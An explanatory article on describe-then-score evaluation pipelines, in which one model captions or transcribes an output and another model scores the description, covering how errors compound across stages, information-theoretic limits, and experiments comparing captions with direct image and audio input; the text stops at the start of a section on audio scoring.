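# Errors in automated evaluation when one model describes an output and another model scores the description

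## How describe-then-score pipelines work

A describe-then-score pipeline is an automated evaluation in which one model writes a description of an output and a later stage scores only that description. Developers build these pipelines because they have more images, sound clips, videos and screenshots to grade than people could review, and because many available grading tools work on text. The model that writes the description, called the describer, may be an image captioner, a speech recogniser that produces a transcript, or a language model that puts the activity inside another neural network into words. The scorer, which turns the description into a score, is either a language model acting as judge or a numerical comparison. The alternative is direct scoring, in which a model grades the original output without a description.

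### One image through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a red cup to the left of a blue plate, and the generator returns a picture with the cup on the right. A captioner describes the picture as "a cup and a plate". A language model compares this caption with the request, finds both objects and no contradiction, and passes the image.

Everything in the caption is true, but it omits the one detail that the generator got wrong. A stricter scorer would not fix this, because no scorer that reads only the caption can distinguish between two images with the same caption. If it failed every image whose caption does not confirm the arrangement, it would also fail correct images, which could easily receive the same five-word caption.

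The same wrong verdict can arise in other ways. The captioner might invent, or confabulate, a detail, writing "a red cup to the left of a blue plate" when the picture shows the cup on the right, and so giving the scorer false evidence. Or the caption might correctly say "a red cup to the right of a blue plate", but the language model might misread it and pass the image because almost every word matches the request. The final score is the same in all these cases, so an investigator has to compare the image, the caption and the verdict to find out which stage failed.

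Describers can also make good outputs look bad. *Direct speech-to-speech translation with a sequence-to-sequence model* (Jia, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a system that translates spoken Spanish into spoken English. The system pronounced the name "Guillermo", but the speech recogniser transcribing the speech for scoring wrote "of the ermo". A text comparison then counts the recogniser's mistake as a translation error.

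### Three final stages

The most flexible scorer is a language model judge. *T3Bench* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses one to grade systems that generate 3D scenes from text prompts. Its pipeline captures images of each scene from 12 directions, and BLIP, an image captioner of the time, describes each image. GPT-4 merges the captions into one and then scores, from 1 to 5, how well the merged caption covers the prompt. The judge is instructed not to mark a scene down for extra content, because generators often add harmless features such as a red beak on a rubber duck. As a result, an invented detail in a caption raises the score if it happens to match the prompt and doesn't lower it if it is irrelevant.

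A judge can also score a caption by using it to answer questions about the image. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this variant CaptionQA. A language model answers the questions from the caption alone, and the score is the share of correct answers. This exposes an omission only if a question covers the missing detail.

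Embedding similarity needs no judge. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vector **a** of the description and the vector **b** of the prompt:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

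Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so that only direction counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Because this single number covers the whole text, it doesn't show which detail went wrong. *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* (2023) tests this kind of score, using the average cosine between a prompt and BLIP captions of the resulting image. The score followed human ratings about as well as the paper's own method when prompts named two subjects, but fell well behind as the number of subjects rose towards five.

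The remaining option is to regenerate the original from the description and compare the two. This is usually done to evaluate the description. In *A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation* (2024), Huang, Zhu and colleagues pass a caption to the image generator DALL-E 3, convert the original and generated pictures into vectors with an image encoder, and compute the cosine similarity. When they tested the method on captions written by people, correct captions averaged about 0.67 and incorrect ones about 0.47. The test was easy, because the incorrect captions printed in the paper describe entirely different scenes, such as a man walking beside a cow instead of a man on a motorcycle. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method detects reversed sides. Even correct captions scored well below 1 because they leave much of the picture unspecified.

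Other groups have changed the final comparison. For *ScaleCap* (2025), 25 volunteers ranked reconstructions of 50 images by their likeness to the originals. *RICO* (2025) uses the procedure to improve captions. A model is given the original and the reconstruction, lists the differences and rewrites the caption to reduce them. Tang and colleagues test whether the reconstruction can replace the original in practical use. They give the reconstructed pictures to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and test it on tasks from ten datasets. The average score was 52.3 with the original images and 43.7 with reconstructions from the best captioner. Scores fell by about 5 points on general questions about a picture but by about 20 on reading text within it, which fits the idea that captions keep the gist and drop fine detail.

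Regeneration also introduces errors. A generator given "a cup and a plate" has to put the cup on one side or the other, so whether the result resembles the original depends partly on chance. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their generator can shift or mirror a layout even when the caption is sound, and that a simplified picture can be easier for the judge than the real one. They have not yet measured how well their scores agree with human judgments of captions.

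*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies the same loop to activations rather than pictures. Activations are the lists of numbers that a language model computes on the way to its answer. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the second step is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the explanation directly. The reconstructions account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals, where always guessing the average activation would account for none. But a description can support a good reconstruction and still get details wrong. The explanations sometimes make plainly false statements about the text the model was processing, such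 as that it mentions a particular king when it refers only to the dynasty.

### Origins

Describe-then-score evaluation is older than language model judges. Speech translation systems produce audio, but the established measures of translation quality compare text with text. *Speech-to-speech Translation between Untranscribed Unknown Languages* (2019) notes that no standard method existed for measuring translation quality on the speech itself. Jia and colleagues transcribed the translated speech and compared the transcript with a reference translation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts the short word sequences two texts share. They treated the score as a lower bound on translation quality, since recognition errors lower it. Even speech synthesised from the reference translations scored only 74.7 on one test set. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) still uses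 this method, alongside measures that work on the audio directly.

In *DALL-EVAL*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) applied a similar method to images. They captioned generated images and compared the captions with the prompts using BLEU and CIDEr, a related measure designed for captions. They traced the idea to papers from 2018 and 2020. They also pointed out that measures that count shared words give different scores to equally good captions of the same picture, such as "There are 2 apples" and "two apples". A language model judge can treat the two as equivalent. When He and colleagues tried both kinds of scorer on 3D scenes, GPT-4's scores were closer to human ratings than word-overlap scores were.

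Researchers studying the inside of neural networks developed the pipeline separately. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain single neurons, the small units whose activity rises and falls as a model processes text. Their method is a form of regeneration that reproduces a neuron's activity instead of an image. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. An explainer model receives the passages that activate a neuron most, along with the neuron's activity on each word, and writes a short explanation. A simulator model receives only the explanation and some further text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each word. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

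OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that GPT-4 explained and scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. Like the cup-and-plate verdict, a low score is ambiguous, because the explanation may be wrong, the simulator may have misapplied it, or the neuron may have no short explanation. The method is still used, and *NeuronScope* (2026) defines its score by the same correlation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) also tries a substitute that needs less computation, the cosine between the embeddings of a new explanation and an existing one. This measures similarity to the existing explanation, which may itself be wrong.

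### Why insert text, and what direct scoring does instead

Cost was an early motive for these pipelines. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) needed to judge whether software agents had completed tasks on websites and phones. They could send screenshots to GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model at the time, but this was relatively expensive and made them dependent on a company's service. A captioner followed by a text-only language model could run on their own machines. Text models were also much better judges than the freely available vision models of the time. However, the open captioner's descriptions initially left out too much detail, so the team had to train it further on 1,263 screenshots with detailed descriptions, which offset some of the savings.

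A description also leaves a record that people can check. If the judge marks an agent as having failed to cancel an order, a person can read the caption to see whether it mentions the order. Text also makes it easier to combine evidence, as with the 12 views of a 3D scene.

One reason to separate description from scoring is to keep the description independent of the expected answer. A model that receives a picture with the question "is this a red cup to the left of a blue plate?" also receives the expected answer and may simply agree with it. A describer that never receives the request can't do this. Pan and colleagues withheld the user's instruction from their captioner because, when they included it, the captioner more often described page elements that would have been relevant to the task but were not on the screen. Without the request, however, the describer may omit details that matter.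 In the cup-and-plate example, it might leave out the positions, while a captioner given the request might report them accurately or invent the ones requested. Withholding the request therefore lowers the risk of invention but raises the risk of omission.

Direct scoring removes this separation and lets the judge see the original output. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), the judge receives the prompt, the image, and a checklist that covers the number of subjects, their colours, and whether left and right are correct from the viewer's position. The checklist directs the model to the detail that "a cup and a plate" leaves out, although it does not guarantee a correct answer. *BideDPO* (2025) uses a simpler method, asking only whether the image depicts the prompt, and reports the percentage of "yes" answers. It also reports a score from CLIP, a model that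 places images and texts in the same vector space, so the cosine between an image and its prompt can be computed without a caption.

### Measures of agreement

To find out whether either kind of evaluation works, researchers compare its scores with human ratings of the original outputs. Three measures recur.

Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. The usual versions are Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, and *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment* (2024) uses both to compare automatic and human rankings of images. Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a pipeline that rates everything two points too high can still have a perfect rank correlation.

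Kappa measures agreement between raters on verdicts such as pass and fail. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two raters each pass 90 percent of items, they will agree on 82 percent by chance, so an observed agreement of 85 percent gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

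All of these measures depend on which items go into the test. If half the pictures in a cup-and-plate test have the two objects on the wrong sides, but every caption reads "a cup and a plate", the pipeline gives every picture the same passing score. Its AUC is then 0.5 and its kappa is 0. If the faulty pictures lack a plate instead, the same pipeline may separate good from bad perfectly.

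## What theory predicts about errors in a chain

Most describers fall between perfect and the captioner that never mentions left and right. They report a fault in some images and miss it in others, and the scorer then adds its own errors. Communication engineers studied how such errors combine long before language models existed. Silverman's 1955 MIT technical report, *On binary channels and their cascades*, analyzes channels that each carry a yes or a no and are joined end to end. A pipeline that ends in pass or fail has much the same form.

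### Two stages in a row

Suppose every output is good or bad, every description makes its output look good or bad, and every verdict is a pass or a fail. Let s₁ be the describer's sensitivity, the share of good outputs whose descriptions make them look good, and c₁ its specificity, the share of bad outputs whose descriptions make them look bad. The scorer is measured against the description, not the output, so its sensitivity s₂ is the share of good-looking descriptions it passes, and its specificity c₂ is the share of bad-looking descriptions it fails.

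A good output can pass in two ways. Either both stages are right, or the description makes the output look bad and the scorer misreads the description. A bad output passes if exactly one stage errs. So

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good}) = s_1 s_2 + (1-s_1)(1-c_2)$$

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad}) = (1-c_1)\,s_2 + c_1(1-c_2)$$

The first of these is the sensitivity of the whole chain, and the second is one minus its specificity. Subtracting the second from the first therefore gives the chain's discrimination, which simplifies to a product:

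$$(s_1+c_1-1)\times(s_2+c_2-1)$$

*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) applies the same algebra to a component in an unreliable circuit. If the component turns a 0 into a 1 with probability a, and a 1 into a 0 with probability b, it multiplies any difference in its input signal by 1 − a − b.

If a describer and a scorer each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, the chain passes a good output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and fails a bad one with the same probability. Each stage has a discrimination of 0.80, and the chain has 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The 0.1 × 0.1 term is the probability that both stages err and the verdict is right by accident.

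Evaluators mostly want to compare systems. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured difference between two systems' pass rates equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's J. In the chain above, a system that is right on 70 percent of items has a measured pass rate of 62.8 percent, and one that is right on 60 percent has 56.4 percent. The 10-point gap shrinks to 6.4 points, so an evaluator needs about two and a half times as many items to detect it with the same confidence.

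The scores also move towards the middle. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected pass rate as the true rate times the discrimination, plus one minus the specificity. In this chain, a true rate of 90 percent becomes 75.6 percent, and a true rate of 20 percent becomes 30.8 percent. The expected and true rates are equal only at 50 percent. This point shifts when the two error rates differ. For a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, it is 75 percent.

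A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of a difference between systems its scores preserve. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3 percent violated a policy. One judge was right on 90 percent of the items and the other on 85 percent. But the less accurate judge caught 76 percent of the violations, while the more accurate one caught 57 percent. The less accurate judge also had higher discrimination, 0.61 against 0.49, so it would preserve more of that difference.

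Since neither factor can exceed 1, a chain never discriminates better than its weaker stage. With a describer at 0.50 and a scorer at 0.90, the product is 0.45. A perfect scorer would raise this only to 0.50, while improving the describer to 0.90 would raise it to 0.81. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) reports a similar pattern: when one language model summarized a text and a second answered questions from the summary, enlarging the first model helped more than enlarging the second. Both stages count equally in the product, so the product rule alone doesn't explain this result. However, the summarizing models came from smaller open families and may have been the weaker stage.

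### Longer chains and the MedJUDGE formula

A different formula appears in work on medical evaluation. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, consider k judges in sequence, each wrong with probability p, and give the risk of error as

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For three judges that are each right 85 percent of the time, this is 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39.

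That figure is the chance that at least one stage errs. It equals the chance of a wrong final verdict only if errors never cancel, and in a chain that relays a single yes or no, some do. Exactly one of the three stages errs in 32.5 percent of cases, exactly two in 5.7 percent, and all three in 0.3 percent. Two reversals restore the original answer, so the verdict is wrong only when one stage or all three err, about 33 percent of the time. EPFL's *Information Theory and Coding Homework 8* (2013) sets the general result as an exercise: n such stages are equivalent to a single stage with error probability

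$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-2p)^n\right)$$

Here 1 − 2p is the discrimination of one stage, so this is the product rule again. The two formulas give increasingly different results as chains grow. With ten stages at the same error rate, at least one errs 80 percent of the time, but the verdict is wrong 49 percent of the time. As more stages are added, the verdict's error rate approaches 50 percent, which is chance level, but does not exceed it.

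The right formula depends on what the stages pass to each other. In Li and colleagues' example, three GPT-4 judges check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. A mistaken safety grade can't cancel a mistaken clarity grade, so 0.39 is the correct probability that a summary receives at least one wrong grade. In a describe-then-score pipeline, the second stage reads the first stage's message, so the 33 percent calculation is closer.

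Both calculations assume that every stage has the same error rate and that the stages err independently. The 33 percent figure also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and that a second error undoes the first. Real descriptions often break the last assumption because they can be wrong in many ways, so errors cancel less often. For example, if a cup is beside a plate, but the caption puts it behind the plate and the scorer takes that to mean "in front", the second error does not restore the true position. The MedJUDGE figure is still an upper limit, because a verdict can be wrong only if at least one stage erred.

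The input of 0.15 is rough because Li and colleagues infer it from coefficients of agreement between judges and human raters, which are not percentages of correct verdicts. They present the result as an illustration. They also write that correlated errors raise the compound figure, but the formula they give for that case lowers it, to about 0.19 at a correlation of 0.6. The figure should fall, because when judges err on the same summaries, more summaries escape error altogether. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related point about the argument that long answers from language models must fail because every added word brings another chance of error. It says the formula behind that argument, (1 − e)ⁿ, is tight only if the errors are independent.

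### When describer and scorer share expectations

The product rule requires a particular kind of independence, in which the scorer is as likely to misread a wrong description as a right one. Sun's version of the condition, for a chain with a third factor in the background, is that the last stage's errors may depend on the signal it receives but not also on that factor.

Two models trained on similar material can share a bias toward what scenes usually look like, which can lead both to miss the same error. Suppose a generator draws a dog with five legs. The captioner may overlook the extra leg and write "a dog standing on grass", and nothing in that description would lead the scorer to reject it. If the captioner does write "a dog with five legs", the scorer may treat the odd detail as a captioning mistake and pass the image anyway.

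The table covers 100 good and 100 bad images. The describer describes 90 of each correctly. In both versions, the scorer passes 90 of the 100 descriptions that look good and fails 90 of the 100 that look bad, so its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The versions differ only in which descriptions the scorer misreads. In the last column, all of its mistakes are on correct descriptions.

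| Image | Description looks | Number of images | Passed if errors are independent | Passed if the scorer accepts every describer mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 90 | 81 | 80 |
| Good | Bad | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Bad | Bad | 90 | 9 | 10 |

With independent errors, the chain passes 82 good images and 18 bad ones, a discrimination of 0.64. With shared expectations, it passes 80 good images and 20 bad ones, and discrimination falls to 0.60. The loss is small because independent errors cancel each other in only one image in a hundred.

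Dependence in the other direction can help a great deal. If the scorer departed from the description exactly where the describer was wrong, every verdict would be correct, although each stage would still score 0.90 when tested separately. Something like this can happen when a scorer knows enough to recognise "of the ermo" as a garbled "Guillermo". Testing the stages separately therefore leaves a wide range of possible results for the chain, from 0.60 to 1.00 in this example, and shared expectations produce the lowest.

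The average also doesn't show which kinds of fault the chain misses. In a set of 100 faulty images, 80 might lack an object that the user asked for and 20 might show an animal with an extra leg. The describer reports all 80 missing objects but only 10 of the extra legs. The scorer rejects every caption that reports a missing object, half of those that report an extra leg, and none that report no fault. The describer therefore reports 90 of the 100 faults, and the scorer would reject 90 of the 100 captions if all of them were correct. If the two models' errors were independent, the product rule would predict that the chain catches 81 faults. It actually catches 85, including all 80 missing objects, but it misses 15 of the 20 extra legs.

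Evaluators have observed this kind of clustering. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were right together, or wrong together, far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest form of the mechanism, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same one. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), which uses several automated steps to build a test for AI reviewers of scientific papers, found that errors in the early steps carried forward but caused only a minority of the later ones. The later errors were concentrated in a subset of difficult papers.

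### How unequal error rates reverse a ranking

When a chain's errors cluster on certain faults, its scores are unfair to systems that make other faults. Two image generators might each fail on 20 requests in 100, one by leaving objects out and the other by adding legs. If good images always pass, the chain just described gives the first generator its true score of 80 percent but gives the second 95 percent, because 15 of the second generator's 20 faulty images pass.

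A pipeline can also put the worse system first. Let system A be truly right 70 percent of the time and system B 65 percent. Perhaps A draws crowded scenes, and captions often leave out something the user requested, so that good images look incomplete. The pipeline then scores A with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. B draws sparse scenes that captions cover more fully, and the pipeline scores it with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. The observed pass rates are

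$$A:\quad 0.70\times0.80+0.30\times0.10=0.59$$

$$B:\quad 0.65\times0.95+0.35\times0.15=0.67$$

System A's true score is 5 points higher than system B's, but its measured score is 8 points lower. The individual verdicts are still fairly accurate, with 83 percent correct for A and 91.5 percent for B. An audit that pooled the two systems would find a sensitivity and a specificity of about 0.87 each and would not reveal that the ranking is reversed.

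Collecting more items reduces sampling noise but not bias, so it makes a false lead look more convincing. With 100 items per system, the false 8-point lead is only slightly larger than its standard error, and a careful analyst would call the comparison inconclusive. With 10,000 items, the lead is nearly twelve times its standard error.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, separates the two effects for a company comparing a changed product with its existing version. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's discrimination on the existing version, plus a bias term that depends on how much the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between the versions. If B is the existing version, A's true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4, and a bias of −12 points then turns it into a deficit of 8. Much smaller differences in sensitivity or specificity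 can also reverse the result when the systems are close in quality. In Schultzberg's example, a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 is three percentage points less sensitive on the new version's outputs, so a real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25.

The bias can never exceed the larger of the two differences between systems, in sensitivity or in specificity. A ranking therefore can't flip while both differences stay below the shrunken true gap. Longer chains shrink the gap more, so they tolerate smaller differences. A single judge with discrimination 0.80 shrinks a 10-point lead to 8 points and can tolerate differences of up to 8 points. The two-stage chain with discrimination 0.64 can tolerate only 6.4. Schultzberg's derivation assumes that the judge's error rates are constant across tasks, and the extra-legs example violates that assumption. In practice, the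 judge's error rates for a system are averages that shift with the mix of faults the system produces.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that judge bias can disturb rankings even when judge accuracy is high. It also cites a result by Brocai and Becker, for the ranking of texts, that disagreement is concentrated in pairs with small quality gaps, which limits the effect on the ranking as a whole. Rankings are most at risk when an evaluator compares close competitors or successive versions of one system.

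### What a scorer cannot recover

Everything so far concerns stages with given error rates. A more general theorem limits what any scorer can do with a description, however capable it is. The theorem uses mutual information, written I(Y; X), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let Y be the fact of whether the output is good, X the output, D the description and V the verdict. If the describer works only from X and the scorer only from D, the data processing inequality states that

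$$I(Y;V)\le I(Y;D)\le I(Y;X)$$

Processing can destroy information about the correct verdict but can't create it. Suppose half the pictures in a test have the cup on the correct side. The pictures carry one bit about which verdict is right. If every caption reads "a cup and a plate", the captions carry zero bits, and so does any verdict based on them. The scorer also receives the user's request, but the request is the same for a correct picture and a mirrored one.

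If each stage in the chain has an accuracy of 0.90, and good and bad outputs are equally common, the output carries 1 bit of information about whether it is good, the description about 0.53 bits and the verdict about 0.32. Sun also describes a sharper version of the inequality, due to Evans and Schulman, which caps the share of information that a noisy stage can pass on. A scorer that errs 10 percent of the time in each direction can pass on at most 64 percent of the information in any description it receives.

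Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between language models and restate it in terms of error rates. They prove that the best achievable error with the original is never higher than with the message, because anyone who has the original can write the same message, apply the same decision rule to it, and be right exactly as often as someone who received only the message. When the original is an image and the message is a caption, an ideal direct judge could always caption the image itself, and it could also look back at the image when the caption was vague.

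Changing the scorer achieves little when the description omits the detail being scored. Suppose a captioner states a cup's position correctly for 60 percent of images and omits it for the other 40 percent. A lenient scorer passes the captions that omit the position, which gives a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.6. A strict scorer fails them, which gives a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 1.0. Discrimination (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.6 in both cases, and also when the scorer decides these captions by coin toss. New instructions to the scorer can trade false passes for false failures, but the two error rates will still add up to 0.4 until the captions improve.

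*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) describes a caption as a lossy channel from image to language. It defines a better caption as one that leaves less uncertainty about which image it came from. The question-answering test in *CaptionQA* (2025) is one way to measure the loss. It has 33,027 multiple-choice questions on 657 images, about 50 per image, so it checks for many details that a caption might omit.

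A scorer can still guess correctly. With four options, blind guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on average. *CapProbe* (2026) therefore adds a fifth option for details the caption does not mention, and it reports accuracy separately for the questions where the judge picked one of the other four. Background knowledge makes guesses more accurate. If 90 percent of a generator's images are correct, a scorer that passes every image is right 90 percent of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish correct images from incorrect ones.

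### When a description makes judging easier

The inequality compares the best possible use of an image with the best possible use of its description, and real judges fall short of both. Tran and Kiela point out that a model may use only part of what it receives. Their proof does not show whether such a model would do better with a good message or with the original. In their tests on questions that require several linked facts, single models matched or beat teams of models that exchanged text, given equal reasoning budgets, except at the very smallest budget. Those tests used only text, so they provide little evidence about judges that interpret images poorly.

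Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that takes the reader's limits into account. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods available to some reader. The usable information in X about Y is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest average prediction loss that any method in 𝒱 can reach without X, and the second is the lowest it can reach with X. Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the encrypted text holds as much information as the plain text by the ordinary measure. For a reader who can't break it, the encrypted text holds almost no usable information, and decryption adds a great deal. They make the same case for image recognition, where networks turn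 raw pixels into features from which a simple classifier can predict the label.

They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing makes existing information easier to use but creates none, so the inequality still holds. A captioner can do the job of the decryption step, as it did for Pan and colleagues, by turning a screenshot that a weak vision model interprets poorly into sentences that a strong text model handles well. The advantage disappears when 𝒱 includes every possible method, because usable information then equals ordinary mutual information, which a description cannot increase.

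Combined with the product rule, this means the pipeline beats a direct judge only if the product of its two stages' discriminations exceeds the direct judge's discrimination. Each stage must therefore discriminate better than the direct judge. Two stages at 0.80 give 0.64, which beats a direct judge at 0.60 but not one at 0.65. The result can differ by type of fault. If the captioner reliably reports missing objects but never mentions left and right, the pipeline may easily beat a direct judge on missing objects, but its discrimination on reversed sides is zero, so even a poor direct judge does better there.

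## Experiments that remove or replace one stage: images, audio, video and software agents

Only experiments can show how well real describers and scorers distinguish better outputs from worse ones. The most useful experiments change one stage and keep the others fixed. Some give the scorer the original output instead of a description, and others replace the describer or the scorer. Many use questions about ordinary pictures and recordings, because questions with known answers are easy to mark. These tests measure how much information a description preserves. A few experiments grade the output of generators and software agents, as an evaluation pipeline must.

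### Answering from an image or from its caption

*CaptionQA* compares accuracy on its multiple-choice questions with the images and with only captions of them. GPT-5 answered nearly 98 percent correctly with the images. With only GPT-5's captions, accuracy was about 9 points lower. The loss was 9.2 to 16.4 points across the strong proprietary models of 2025, and about 11 to 32.4 points across the open ones.

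These figures are approximate. GPT-5 answered from the images, but Qwen2.5-72B answered from GPT-5's captions, so the loss includes any difference in accuracy between the two models. That difference is probably small, since Qwen2.5-72B was only slightly less accurate than GPT-5 when both answered from the same captions. The way questions were selected also affects the loss. A question entered the test automatically if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both picked the intended answer from the image, and human reviewers repaired or discarded the others. This guarantees both models high scores on the images, which makes their captions look somewhat worse by comparison.

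The loss also depended on the subject. GPT-5 lost about 5 points on product pages, 7 on documents and 14 on the kind of scenes a robot has to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 9, 8 and 29 points respectively.

How well a model answered questions about images was a poor guide to how well it captioned them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, were 1.1 points apart when they answered from images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen2.5-72B answered from their captions. A developer who chooses a describer by its score on ordinary image questions could easily choose the wrong one.

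*CaptionQA* also varies the captioner's instructions. A request for a very short caption produced about 20 words. The prompt "Describe this image in detail" produced more than 300 words and raised accuracy by an average of 34 points, while asking for a very long caption added less than another half point. With the short captions, the reader chose "cannot answer" for 74 percent of questions about spatial relations in natural images, the kind of detail that matters in the cup-and-plate example.

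When the captioner was given a list of categories to cover, accuracy fell in 23 of 25 categories compared with the very long captions. The average change was a loss of 10.8 points, even though the list produced the longest captions. In one example, GPT-5 filled in the list like a form and gave little detail under each item. Evaluators should compare a checklist with a plain request before adding it to the describer's instructions.

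### Changing the model that reads the caption

*CapProbe* keeps the captions fixed and varies the language model that reads them. Three models answered the same questions using captions from the three best captioners. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Captioner | Read by Qwen3-32B | Read by Qwen3-8B | Read by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 43.3 | 78.2 |
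| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1 | 38.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.9 | 38.1 | 73.1 |

Changing the reader changed a captioner's score by as much as 36 points, while changing the captioner changed scores by at most 7. *CapProbe* attributes most of the shift to guessing. When a caption doesn't mention the detail a question asks about, some readers readily choose the option for that case, while others pick one of the four substantive answers and are sometimes right. Scores from different readers therefore can't be compared.

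The three captioners ranked in the same order with every reader, which is reassuring if only the ranking matters. But with Qwen3-8B as the reader, second and third place were just half a point apart, and the test did not include the benchmark's other ten captioners, several of which scored within a point of each other. The result is therefore weak evidence that close competitors would keep their order.

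The full results also indicate that omissions separated the captioners much more than false details did. When Qwen3-32B committed to an answer, it was right about 93 or 94 percent of the time for all 13 captioners. The share of questions it could answer from the captions varied far more, from 36 percent for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 74 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the design favours this result because the questions concern things that are in the picture. Inventing a cat doesn't lower a caption's score unless a question touches on the cat. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the notes on which the questions are based and helped to write the questions, so the questions may favour details that it tends to mention.

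### Captions of sound

In *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) vary both the describer and the reader. They use two benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR, each with 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reader, accuracy on MMAU and MMAR was 70.9 and 71.8 percent using Gemini's own captions, 68.9 and 65.5 percent using captions from a specialised open captioner, and 61.7 and 61.6 percent using only transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper.

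The transcripts left out information about music and other non-speech sounds. On MMAU's speech questions, they scored slightly higher than Gemini's captions, 79.0 percent against 77.5, but they scored 13 points lower on music and 16 points lower on other sounds. The overall score of 61.7 percent does not show this difference.

Lu and colleagues then kept Gemini's captions and changed the model that read them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished within about 2 points of each other on both benchmarks. Open models varied much more. On MMAU, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.6 percent. Even the best models levelled off at around 70 percent, so Lu and colleagues conclude that caption quality is a critical bottleneck.

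Their own comparison with direct audio input suggests a narrower conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.6 percent on MMAU and 74.7 percent on MMAR when given the audio, and replacing the audio with its captions lowered the scores by only 0.7 and 2.9 points. Most of its mistakes remained without the captions. A better captioner might still help, but it would have to interpret sound better than Gemini did, not just describe it in more detail.

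Weaker models often did better with captions than with audio. Lu and colleagues gave eight open language models the same audio encoder and trained only the part that connects the encoder to the language model. On MMAR, all eight scored higher with Gemini's captions than with the audio, by 4 to 14 points. On MMAU, four did better with captions, three did better with audio, and one scored the same. This fits the theory of usable information. The results would differ if the captioner were no stronger than the model reading its captions, and they also depend on the benchmark. Audio Flamingo 3, a model built for audio, scored 73.3 percent on MMAU from audio, higher than every model that read captions, but only 58.6 percent on MMAR.

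### One audio model, three ways of scoring

*AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) comes closer to a real evaluation by grading clips from systems that generate sound from text and comparing those grades with human ratings of the same clips. Its main test uses one audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in three ways.

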